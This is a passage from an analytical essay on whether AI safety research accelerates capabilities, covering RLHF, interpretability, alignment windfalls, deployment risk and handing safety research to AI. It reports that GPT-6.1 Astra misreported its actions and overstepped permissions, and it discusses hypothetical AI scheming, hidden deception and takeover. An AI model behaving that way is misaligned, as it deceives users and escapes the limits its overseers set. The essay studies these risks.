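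Another critic argued that the safety work on the method achieved nothing if companies would have adopted it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replies that doing something sooner matters, and that harm has to be weighed against benefit. That's correct, but if an early start gave alignment researchers extra years with the method, it gave product teams those years as well.

Christiano acknowledges that the benefit may have been smaller than he hoped. He had planned to build more ambitious methods on top of human feedback, such as having models debate each other, and expected them to start working on fairly small models. He underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could perhaps have worked on something else until others developed human feedback training. If I were a funder, I would find this the more worrying objection, because it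 implies a smaller safety benefit without relying on any claim about ChatGPT.

### Reinforcement learning after human feedback

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to make models better at reasoning. The model attempts a maths problem or a coding task, a program rather than a person checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

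Human feedback training's possible role in reviving reinforcement learning may be the largest omission from the 2023 argument. The Stanford researcher Christopher Potts recalls in passing, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), that reinforcement learning went from "deeply unfashionable" to the hottest topic in the field "seemingly overnight in 2022", the year of InstructGPT and ChatGPT. If human feedback training made reinforcement learning respectable for language models, alignment research deserves some of the credit or blame for reasoning models. The timing is only suggestive, though. Rewarding a model for correct answers is a fairly obvious idea, and people with no interest in safety had every reason to try it.

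Researchers now widely debate whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new reasoning or, in OpenAI's word, "unlocks" what the original training put there. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes studies on both sides.

Much of the recent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a small model whose score on 120 hard competition problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after reinforcement learning. They had the untrained model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's word wherever the two models' top-ranked next words differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. The few borrowed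 words changed the text that followed, and the answers became almost twice as long.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When the researchers gave the untrained model 64 attempts at each problem, it solved all 29. They conclude that short training mostly brings out existing ability, while longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning. *Beyond the Black Box*, however, cites a study in which models developed strategies absent from the original model after long enough training with periodic resets. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can take a model past its starting limits.

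There is a theoretical limit in the background. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that a common family of these methods can make no progress on a problem if the model never produces a correct answer to it. "Never" is a demanding condition, however. A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability

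1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 5% and k at 64, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 96%. By the standard of these experiments, the model already has the ability, but a user who gets one answer and can't check it has only a 5% chance of getting a correct one.

Reliability matters even more when a model has to take many steps. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a twenty-step task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 82% of the time, although it may have learned nothing new about any step. The finding that training mainly unlocks existing abilities is therefore only limited reassurance, because human feedback training can still make a model much more capable by making it more reliable.

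### Induction heads and the hungry hippo

Interpretability's best-known contribution to capabilities began with Anthropic's work on *induction heads*, small mechanisms inside a Transformer. When a word comes up again, an induction head finds its earlier appearance and copies whatever came next. The researchers argued that such mechanisms account for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

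Transformers do this with *attention*, which compares every word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models instead keep a running summary of the text, so their computation grows almost in proportion to its length, but they used to be worse at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the work on induction heads to find out why. They tested several designs on a simplified version of the induction head's task, recalling the symbol that followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. Existing state space models failed, so the researchers designed a new layer, H3, that could store symbols and compare them.

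They also measured perplexity on web text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The toy task used tiny two-layer models, and the perplexity test used larger ones:

| Design | Score on the toy task | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 20.6 |
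| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not reported | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap between state space models and Transformers, which is evidence that interpretability can guide design. The hybrid in the last row, which drew the most notice, beat the Transformer by 1.0. But the older design, also with two attention layers added, beat the Transformer by 0.8, so the layer inspired by induction heads contributed only about 0.2 of the hybrid's gain.

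In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) also used an induction head task, along with a copying task, to study the weaknesses of earlier state space models. They concluded that those models could not choose what to remember based on content. A Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size and generated text about five times as fast as Transformers of similar size.

If twice the size counts as twice the training compute, Mamba's gain equals about 110 days of compute growth at a tenfold yearly rate. If interpretability's work on induction heads deserves a tenth of the credit, it contributed 11 days. Even that figure assumes that leading developers adopt the design and that nobody would otherwise have found it. Fu and colleagues also used a similar recall task that didn't come from Anthropic's work, and the older designs scored 78% and 86% on it, visibly worse than attention.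 The induction head task made the weakness much more obvious, but researchers could have noticed it without that task.

### Hendrycks's challenge

In a forum exchange, Hendrycks maintained that interpretability had "pretty much zero capabilities externalities" and challenged people who worry about it to name one substantial state-of-the-art advance that it had decisively influenced. Someone replied with Hyena, a successor to H3 that also drew on the induction head research and was expected to handle much longer texts. Interpretability did influence Hyena, but hardly decisively, and Hyena's advantages were still unproven at the time.

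Potts gives a longer list, though for the opposite reason, since he was answering people who think interpretability is useless. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus built a state-of-the-art image classifier using a new method for tracing a network's decisions. Researchers who studied attention found that models put strangely large weight on certain tokens, which led to several improvements. The discovery of "register tokens" improved Transformers for images. Others studied how Transformers represent the position of each word and found better ways to encode it, which helped make today's very long prompts possible.

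The image classifier seems to me a fair answer to Hendrycks's literal question, and long prompts are a large advance. But Potts counts informal analysis and "heuristic experimentation" as interpretability, while Hendrycks was thinking of transparency research as safety researchers practise it. Most of Potts's examples came from people trying to improve their models. These examples show that understanding networks can help capabilities, which is the third step of the argument, but they don't show that safety research has contributed much.

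A looser definition of interpretability can make its record look even worse. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Shovelain and McKernon, 2023) includes DeepMind's Chinchilla result, a discovery about how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power, which led directly to a better model. But DeepMind found it by comparing the performance of finished models, which doesn't require looking inside a network.

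Recent studies of reinforcement learning suggest how much analysis can now improve performance. Zhang and colleagues raised the untrained model's score from 10.0% to 13.2% without training, by forcing one opening word. Their word-swapping method also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the fully trained model. Because it runs both models at every step, they offer it as a diagnostic, not a product. Their method compares outputs, whereas *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* uses interpretability tools to track internal changes. Injecting one such change directly into the untrained model recovered only a small fraction of the gain from training.

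Anthropic has already used its natural language autoencoders to find faulty training data, and Amodei says the company will try to use interpretability commercially to gain "a unique advantage", especially where customers need decisions explained. He invites competitors who dislike this to invest in interpretability too. Potts wants the field to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to better models, and to "diversify away from AI safety". Few people were trying to improve models this way when the existing record was compiled, so it may be a poor guide to how interpretability will affect capabilities if many more people try.

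### Why a small effect is hard to read

If Hendrycks is right that safety-motivated interpretability has done very little for capabilities, one explanation is that understanding a network and improving it are largely separate jobs. Another is that the tools are still too weak to help with either safety or capabilities, and will help with both once they improve. Bushnaq's claim that the two benefits are roughly proportional predicts the record Hendrycks cites, as long as understanding stays shallow.

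The safety record helps to distinguish between these explanations. Good tools with little overlap should have produced clear safety successes by now, without matching capabilities gains. Potts, an interpretability enthusiast, says he still can't point to such a success. He gives the example of the sycophantic version of ChatGPT. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes by ordinary investigation, and fixed it by changing the training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a mechanism inside the network that caused it. If his own job depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on massive behavioural testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

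This favours the explanation that the tools are weak. The natural language autoencoders also support it, since they brought modest gains in both finding hidden motives and product debugging at about the same time, but one tool isn't enough to establish a trend.

A lack of lasting successes may also be only weak evidence that interpretability does little for capabilities. Commenting on the H3 case, Chan observed that very few proposed improvements to neural networks survive as models grow, whatever inspired them. The exceptions he and others could think of were a handful of basic components, such as attention. He therefore thought H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. Suppose that one idea in a hundred lasts, and that interpretability has inspired ten. The chance that none of the ten lasts is about 90%. If interpretability made ideas five times as likely to last, the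 chance would still be about 60%. An empty record would thus be only 1.5 times as likely if interpretability didn't help as if it did, and a single lasting success could outweigh all the failures together.

### Whether to publish

If the danger lies in a few future discoveries, researchers could keep working and be careful about whom they tell. Hobbhahn and Chan started their discussion partly because H3 had alarmed people. They found no general rule, but they say a decision to publish should depend on how easily a result advances alignment compared with how easily it advances capabilities. They recommend showing results with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations first, and publishing the rest widely. They also warn that someone who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about whether publishing a major one is safe.

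Soares goes further in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He wants researchers from different organisations to form a network, share their findings freely within it, and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He doesn't think interpretability research has to go private yet, and he would much rather see open capabilities research do so first. He admits that secrecy would slow the field down.

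Some of the researchers whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted doubted that keeping research secret was the right response to its dangers. Stephen Casper suggested that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, took a similar view but cared more about the field's culture. He wanted the field to reward people for understanding models, and feared that improving their performance would earn the most status instead. He also thought newcomers worried far too much, since a first project is unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough.

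Shovelain and McKernon suggest choosing safer topics within interpretability. They think it is safer to study a model's values than its plans, because developers could use what they learn about plans to train the model to plan better. They also consider explanations for humans much safer than explanations that an AI could use to improve itself. That distinction was easier to make in 2023 than it is now, because natural language autoencoders produce ordinary English, which an AI system doing research can read as well as any person can.

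A commenter who writes as 1a3orn objected to secrecy. Soares's proposal makes most sense if interpretability will succeed through one big insight, which a small group could keep to itself. 1a3orn thinks of interpretability as a technology that improves through use. Early cars were bad, and thousands of small changes made them good. PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks, improved because many people used it, complained about it and rewrote parts of it. A standard interpretability package would need many people to do the same, which a closed network couldn't provide.

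1a3orn accepts that this would speed up capabilities. In the comment's example, capabilities are six months further ahead after five years, but everyone can look inside their models fairly easily, and does. Christiano's numbers can be used to estimate how much the package would have to achieve to offset the acceleration. If a month of acceleration does as much harm as losing ten months of safety research, six months does as much harm as losing five years of it, so the package would have to double what the safety field achieves over the whole period. If a month of acceleration does only as much harm as losing one month of safety research, a 10% improvement would be enough.

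Another participant in the debate doubts that the understanding would last. In this view, people who understand their networks better use the knowledge to build larger and more complicated ones, until they are as confused as before. An AI could also be hard to understand as a whole even if all its parts were well understood. The same participant admired Anthropic's published work on Transformers and was glad to have read it, but thought publishing it had probably done harm.

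Secrecy poses another problem when the researchers work for an AI company. Keeping a discovery inside Anthropic or Google DeepMind stops competitors from using it, but not the colleagues best placed to turn it into a stronger model. Soares's network would require members to withhold results from their own employers, and Amodei's commercial plans suggest that an employer might object.

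## Whether making AI safe enough to deploy counts as a capabilities gain

An AI company can profit from a safety result without building a more intelligent model, because customers pay less for a system that misbehaves. Suppose a bank is thinking of having an AI agent handle its customers' requests. Each request the agent handles properly saves $5. Each time it does something it had no permission to do, such as moving money without asking, the bank spends $100 putting things right. If the agent oversteps in 5% of cases, the bank can expect

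0.95 × $5 − 0.05 × $100 = −$0.25

per request, so it wouldn't want the agent even for free. If safety researchers reduce the rate to 3%, the same sum comes to $1.85 and the bank has a reason to buy. The model may score exactly as it did before on every test of reasoning.

The extra revenue can help pay for stronger systems, and the seller's engineers can trust the agent with more of their research. Failures can also cost the seller money. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, an essay from the AI research-assistant company Elicit, notes that Google's parent company, Alphabet, briefly lost $100 billion in value after launch adverts contained a factual error.

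### Two meanings of capability

Christiano and Hendrycks both accept that safety has commercial value, but disagree about how much that value matters and whether to call it a capabilities gain. In their forum exchange, Christiano argued that unreliability is a major obstacle to many uses of AI, so robustness work that helps real systems also makes products more valuable. He felt even more strongly about honesty research, which looked "huge from a commercial perspective" because systems that confidently state falsehoods were a serious obstacle for a company like Google. He expects such overlaps to be common because much of the field's progress, and many kinds of safety progress, come from solving problems that already exist.

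Hendrycks replied that making something more valuable is different from raising general capabilities. His example was adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to fool it. Improving robustness lowers accuracy on ImageNet, so he doesn't count it as capabilities work, even if customers might like the result. If it became the best way to raise that accuracy, he would expect many capabilities researchers to start working on it and would want safety researchers to work on something else.

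He admits that companies are more likely to deploy systems that people regard as safe, and that this could bring the dangers sooner. But he calls the effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly, and thinks that worrying too much about it leads to absurd conclusions. Talking about extinction risk also draws attention to AI and may attract investment, but that is a poor reason to keep quiet about the risk.

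The comparison with public discussion shows that some acceleration can be worth accepting, but not that the commercial effect is small. Suppose that a safety technique brings AI companies $200 million of new revenue in a year, that they spend half of it on development, and that the whole industry spends $1 trillion. Spending then rises by 0.01%. Christiano guessed that 10% more capabilities researchers would speed up research by about 3%. If the same percentage increase in spending has the same effect, the technique speeds up progress by 0.003%, or about 16 minutes over the year. That is roughly what five average capabilities researchers contributed in the worked estimate for the debugging tool.

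A technique that opened up a $20 billion market would be worth about 26 hours. So Hendrycks is probably right about most safety projects but could be badly wrong about a few. The effect is smaller if the new customers would otherwise have bought from a rival, because the industry as a whole then earns little more.

The choice of definition matters a great deal when someone sorts projects into safe and unsafe ones:

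| Work | Raises general abilities | Makes deployment more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to report honestly what it did | Little, if at all | Yes |
| Adversarial robustness | No, and may lower accuracy | Yes, where people attack the system |
| Filters that block help with weapons | No | Yes, if the company won't release a model without them |
| Interpretability tools for debugging | Sometimes | Yes |
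| Theory about systems far more powerful than today's | Rarely | Hardly at all for now |

If only the middle column counts as a capabilities gain, broad safety work can often avoid producing one. If the last column counts too, nearly all practical safety work is capabilities work, and the conclusion of the four-step argument is easy to reach. But a project's breadth is then weak evidence that it adds capabilities, because narrow work can also make deployment more likely. A filter that blocks questions about weapons is about as narrow as safety work gets, yet a company's decision to release a model can depend on it. If 95% of narrow projects make deployment more likely, learning that a project is broad can hardly raise the estimated chance that it counts as capabilities work.

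Hendrycks's list of general capabilities also includes qualities that customers pay for, such as helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions. Training on human feedback improves both without obviously making a model more intelligent. Christiano complains that people use "capabilities" for anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, and he thinks the case for avoiding externalities is especially weak under that definition. Anyone weighing a project's downsides can avoid this dispute by estimating its technical and commercial effects separately and adding them up, since both can bring dangerous systems closer.

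### Critch on who receives the research

AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines", meaning that they bring powerful AI closer. Companies adopt better ways to make a system do what people want almost at once, both in their products and in tools for their own developers. Someone building an unsafe system can use an obedient model as a coding assistant and a truthful one to answer questions.

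Critch thinks bringing powerful AI closer can sometimes make people safer, for example by preventing an overhang of unused computing power, so he doesn't conclude that safety research is bad. He was also glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because this helped the public understand what was happening. He concludes that no technical advance is safe in itself. In his view, whether an advance helps depends on the people and institutions that receive it, so researchers should work out who will use their ideas and for what. He admits he has no simple method for this.

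Whether safety research reduces risk seems to depend on the institutions that use it. If researchers find a way to make agents respect the limits of their permissions, a company with outside auditors and a strict release policy might use it to make its existing agents safer. A company in a hurry might use it to justify giving its agents wider permissions, and end up with as much risk as before.

The "almost always" claim is harder to assess. Critch bases it on experience rather than data, and it covers accelerations of any size, including those of only a few minutes. It also fits poorly with theory that matters only for much more powerful systems, since companies have little immediate use for such theory. That kind of research is less likely to happen without safety-minded researchers, but it is more likely to turn out irrelevant.

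### Techniques that developers adopt unprompted

Other people regard commercial value as an advantage. An *alignment tax*, in the general sense, is the extra resources needed to build an aligned system rather than an equally capable unaligned one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that researchers should look for techniques that make a system more capable by making it more aligned. It describes the commercial pull towards powerful AI as practically impossible to resist, and argues that such a technique would be better than one that improved safety alone, because developers who don't care about catastrophe would still adopt it to compete.

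A less effective safety technique can reduce total risk more if more developers adopt it. Suppose ten developers contribute equally to the total risk. If one technique halves a developer's risk but makes its models worse, and only two developers adopt it, total risk falls by 10%. If another reduces a developer's risk by only a fifth but makes its models better, so that all ten adopt it, total risk falls by 20%, before allowing for any acceleration.

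The post's main example is human feedback training, which every leading developer adopted. It cites a 2022 Anthropic result in which alignment training improved the abilities of large models, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability. It also says that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did four times as well on a difficult jailbreak test, and attributes this to training that rewards each step of the model's reasoning. In the writers' survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capabilities than those colleagues were. The survey is informative about opinion in the field, but respondents had an obvious interest in the work going ahead.

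*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines a similar idea more precisely. A "windfall" is an investment that a company expects to help align transformative AI and also to increase its profits within three to twelve months. The main example is Elicit's own product, which divides research tasks into small steps that people can check. Its customers pay for accuracy because their reputations depend on it. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* compares alignment to the F-16 fighter, whose light design military leaders at first dismissed as naïve. These essays are good evidence that a company can sell reliability, but much weaker evidence that the kind of reliability customers want would prevent a catastrophe.

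A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* raises a similar doubt about human feedback training. The people judging a model's answers usually reward both helpfulness and harmlessness. The commenter doubts that rewarding only helpfulness would hurt the model's capabilities, and thinks it might improve them. The writers correctly reply that the training does far more than teach a model to refuse requests. But a competitor could still keep the profitable part of the technique and leave out the costly part.

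Another commenter notes that alignment research can make AI more useful on average while safe advanced AI remains harder to build than dangerous advanced AI. The writers accept this. They say they hope for techniques powerful enough to draw developers away from dangerous designs, and they call the idea of a negative tax speculative. Developers have clearly adopted human feedback training, but nobody has shown that it can draw them away from dangerous designs.

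### When wider deployment outweighs greater safety

Whether a commercially useful safety technique reduces risk depends on how much safer it makes the system and how much it increases the system's use. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of deploying a system without a piece of safety research and a 90% chance with it. Without the research, deployment has a 10% chance of leading to disaster.

| Case | Chance of deployment | Chance of disaster if deployed | Total risk |
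|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Research with a large safety gain | 90% | 4% | 3.6% |
| Research with a small safety gain | 90% | 8% | 7.2% |

The system is safer in both of the last two cases, but total risk is higher than before in the last one. The break-even point is where 90% of the new chance of disaster equals the old total of 5%:

5% / 0.9 ≈ 5.6%

More generally, if deployment rises from d₀ to d₁, the chance of disaster given deployment has to fall to less than d₀/d₁ of what it was. Here it has to fall by at least 44%.

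A company decides whether to deploy mostly on the basis of known faults, but disaster may come from faults nobody has noticed. Suppose that 4 of the original 10 percentage points of risk come from failures that show up in tests or ordinary use, and the other 6 from hidden ones, such as a tendency to deceive people only when the stakes are high. If researchers fix every visible failure and none of the hidden ones, the chance of disaster given deployment falls to 6%, but total risk rises to 5.4% because deployment becomes more likely. If 7 points were visible and 3 hidden, the same work would reduce total risk to 2.7%.

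Now suppose researchers fix only the 6 points of hidden failures. Customers notice no difference, so the chance of deployment stays at 50%, and total risk falls to 2%. This work does a lot of good in this example, but it wouldn't count as a windfall, and a company guided only by next year's profits would have little reason to pay for it.

Research can also make deployment less likely. If a new test reveals a serious hidden fault and the chance of deployment falls from 50% to 30%, total risk falls to 3% even if nobody knows how to fix the fault. Broadly useful tests for deception or dangerous abilities could therefore slow deployment, and a method for fixing the faults they find would speed it up again.

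The example so far assumes that nothing bad happens if the company holds its system back. In practice a rival might deploy one instead. Let r be the chance of disaster in that case. The break-even point then becomes

(5% + 0.4 × r) / 0.9

If r is 5%, the break-even point rises to about 7.8%. If r is 10%, as high as the risk from the company's own unimproved system, any safety gain is worthwhile, because deployment would happen anyway. Much of the disagreement about commercially useful safety work may come from different guesses about r. People who expect rivals to deploy regardless will welcome almost any improvement, while people who think visible failures are holding back the whole industry will want a much larger one.

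Small safety gains are most dangerous when they are just enough to persuade a company to deploy. Companies don't bear the full cost of a global disaster, so they may accept more risk than is good for everyone else. If a company would deploy at an 8% risk of disaster but not at 10%, a modest improvement can do net harm. Net harm is more likely if safety is all or nothing, so that a little research makes a system look much safer without making it much less likely to cause a disaster.

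### Release decisions in 2026

In 2026 safety concerns held back several models. In August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The concern was that the model might be dangerously capable, rather than too unreliable.

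GPT-6.1 Astra was more like the bank's agent. OpenAI planned to release it in October but cancelled the release in September because it fell short on safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

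This supports Christiano's point about honesty, since OpenAI gave up the release of a more capable model partly because the model was deceptive. A technique that fixed both faults in September could have let OpenAI release GPT-6.1 Astra without improving the model's general abilities. Such a technique could also have been quite narrow. When a model has to pass every test before release, fixing its last remaining fault can matter more than a broad improvement, so narrow research can produce this kind of acceleration too.

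The later release is harder to interpret because OpenAI may have made many changes between the two models. The dates alone don't show that safety research made the release of GPT-6.2 Astra possible. They also don't show whether hidden failures became rarer along with visible ones, and the break-even calculation depends on that.

Companies also decide what counts as safe enough. Shortly before OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic maintained that it had no need to slow down because its safeguards were already strong enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On November 30 Anthropic announced its own pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. Amodei wants better filters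 against misuse before general release resumes. Building those filters would be fairly narrow safety work, and finishing them would directly bring deployment forward.

Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is too slow. If Anthropic waits until it meets this standard, alignment research that gets it there will bring a more intelligent model sooner. Hendrycks's before-and-after test would not detect this effect, because the research needn't change any existing model's score. If Anthropic would start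 training in January regardless, the same research would make the new model safer without bringing it sooner.

A company can still use a model it withholds from the public to build the next one, which is the other route Critch describes. Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop its successor. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

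Nolan also reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors reward safety, because it reflects one morning's trading in a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier. Investors may also have liked the proposed legislation, which would slow Anthropic's rivals too.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes another way safety practices can spread without making models more capable. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Almost without fail, he says, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, competition for staff can give companies some of the incentive to adopt safety practices that advocates of a negative alignment tax expect from competition for customers. Amodei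 admits that the approach works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

The 2026 decisions are also evidence that developers will adopt some safety measures that don't pay for themselves. OpenAI gave up a finished product, and Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work. But these companies have so far accepted delays of weeks or months. Only a much longer or more expensive delay would show whether they would accept a large alignment tax while a rival refused to.

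## Whether AI can be made better at safety research alone

The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying applies only to research on building stronger models, so the company could use its new model for safety research during those days. An AI that did this research well would help with a wider range of safety work than any other aid proposed so far. It would also be a hard test for the four-step argument, which implies that whatever makes an AI better at safety research will also make it better at designing its successor. Some researchers hope to avoid that side effect by training only the skills most useful for safety research.

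### Handing safety research to AI

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny consider letting AI systems do nearly all the work of aligning their successors, handling outside threats and choosing a strategy. They would much prefer more time, but think people in a great hurry may have no better option. They would hand over to a model only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker models are less likely to scheme and their work is easier for people to check. Speed is a poor reason to wait for a stronger model, because if people need several months to make the handover safe, it matters little whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times as fast as they do.

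The first model needn't be perfect, because it would help make its successors more trustworthy. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that, given a good start and about a month's lead over rivals, the AI would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks. Most of the difficulty is getting that good start, and they largely assume that other work has already dealt with scheming.

A model might be able to automate engineering and still be bad at messy conceptual questions, at anticipating safety problems, or at making decisions when it will never find out whether they were right. Companies have little commercial reason to fix this, since progress on such skills is hard to measure. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest training on tasks that need similar judgement but that people can score, such as forecasting. They also suggest collecting data from human experts and running experiments to find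 out which kinds of training carry over to the skills they want. The plan depends on skills carrying over between tasks, so the training could also help capabilities research.

They accept that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable" and aim for a relative gain. If the training brings forward the date when AI can take over safety research by a months, and the date when AI becomes dangerous by b months, then AI has a − b more months to do safety research before the danger arrives, and everyone else has b fewer. If a is six and b is one, AI gets five extra months, which at ten times human speed are worth 50 months of human work. People negotiating a treaty to limit AI lose a month and may get nothing in return.

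Wei Dai has long argued for making AI better at philosophy. His *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026) proposes making it better at strategy too. An AI that was good enough at strategy might realise that building its own successor was too dangerous, and help to persuade people to pause. Dai thinks strategy may be easier to train than philosophy, because the goal is clearer and the skill builds on simpler kinds of strategy that people already know how to train. The AI would have to work through argument and advice, because if it simply refused to help with capabilities research, companies could treat the refusal as a fault and train it away.

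Dai warns that the plan could backfire if the AI is misaligned, because better strategic skills would help it take over. One commenter expects strategic competence to rise with general capability, so training it separately would add little. Another points out that many people already think it unwise to build superintelligence now but lack the power to coordinate the world. An AI adviser that agreed with them would not necessarily give them that power.

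### Weaknesses that both kinds of research share

The forum post accused people of inconsistency for calling such work easy and closely related to general skills but harmless. It starts from the simpler objection that the same weaknesses make today's models poor at both alignment research and AI research in general. The models weigh evidence badly, get lost in messy conceptual questions and are unreliable when a task has no known answer. The post grants that alignment probably needs more philosophical breakthroughs than capabilities research does, so some philosophical skills may favour safety. But training a model to reason well about one messy subject may require improving its reasoning about messy subjects generally.

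A test by Kirgis and colleagues, which MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises, suggests that poor judgement does hold back research by AI. They gave leading AI agents the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, along with six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing power and the right hardware. The agents did the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original researchers scored the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, failed to abandon approaches that weren't working and responded unimaginatively to flaws in the research design. Two papers are a small sample, though a newer model repeated nearly all of these failures.

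As AI gets better at engineering, improving its judgement will speed up research more. Suppose judgement takes 20% of a project's time and engineering takes 80%. If AI makes the judgement five times as fast, research goes only about 1.2 times as fast, as in the example of the debugger. Now suppose AI has already made the engineering ten times as fast, so the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its original time. Making the judgement five times as fast then cuts this to 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, and research goes about 2.3 times as fast as before. Both safety and capabilities projects would speed up in this way.

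The second concern raised in the post is that training methods spread. Even if a method only made a model better at philosophy, companies that saw it work could try it on research planning, and a vague description might be enough for them to copy it. The post cites step-by-step prompting as a method that spread far beyond its first use.

People who hand over research they can't check also need an AI that is both competent and honest. The writer expects models to become competent anyway as they improve, but thinks honesty will be harder to achieve, and so would rather work on alignment directly, even if the acceleration did no harm. A commenter replies that current models are already aligned enough for extra competence to be useful, and that Claude Opus 5.5 helps far more with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 did. That is a good reply for research that people can still check, but it doesn't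 help much with the full handover Greenblatt and Stastny have in mind, where nobody could check the most important conclusions.

### How far training carries over

The same commenter, who builds datasets for testing and training these skills, thinks some of the skills overlap very little with AI research. The best candidates are in normative philosophy, which asks questions such as what an AI ought to value. An engineer can soon test a prediction that a new network design will work, but no experiment settles questions like these. A model could get better at arguing about them without getting better at predicting experiments.

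The evidence on transfer is thin and mixed. The post mentions that training models on logic problems has improved their scores on separate maths benchmarks, but logic and maths are closely related, and both have definite answers. The commenter reports that, according to capabilities researchers, training on one type of task usually doesn't carry over very far in smaller training runs. When the commenter proposes a philosophy dataset, these researchers often say it is too remote from what customers ask for to help much. They have a commercial reason to notice if it did help, so their lack of interest is mildly reassuring. However, training models to follow instructions seems to carry over to a wide range of tasks.

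Skills can also fail to carry over where one would expect them to. While working on a decision theory dataset, the commenter saw two older Claude models justify a choice on the grounds that 0 is greater than 1. The commenter doesn't remember them making such mistakes in other subjects. If a model's arithmetic can fail when the topic changes to decision theory, progress in decision theory may not improve its engineering much. However, this is one person's recollection of old models, and a few training examples might have fixed the problem.

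These cases would make sense if general habits, such as following instructions or thinking for longer, carry over easily to other subjects, while knowledge of a subject mostly helps only within it. Collecting philosophers' arguments would then be safer than inventing a new way to train reasoning. The commenter recommends this kind of work, including recording philosophers' conversations and writing better instructions for the AI systems that grade philosophical answers. Improving AI graders should help philosophy more than engineering, because engineers can often check results with a program instead.

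The two kinds of research also seem to share a need for creativity, but the commenter thinks philosophy would be a strange way to train it, since anyone who wanted more creative AI engineers would train them on engineering. Suppose a model makes a million attempts at a problem and one is brilliant. In maths or programming, an automatic check can find that attempt, and training can reward it. In philosophy, a judge who was right 99% of the time would approve the brilliant attempt along with about 10,000 bad ones, so training would mostly reward mistakes.

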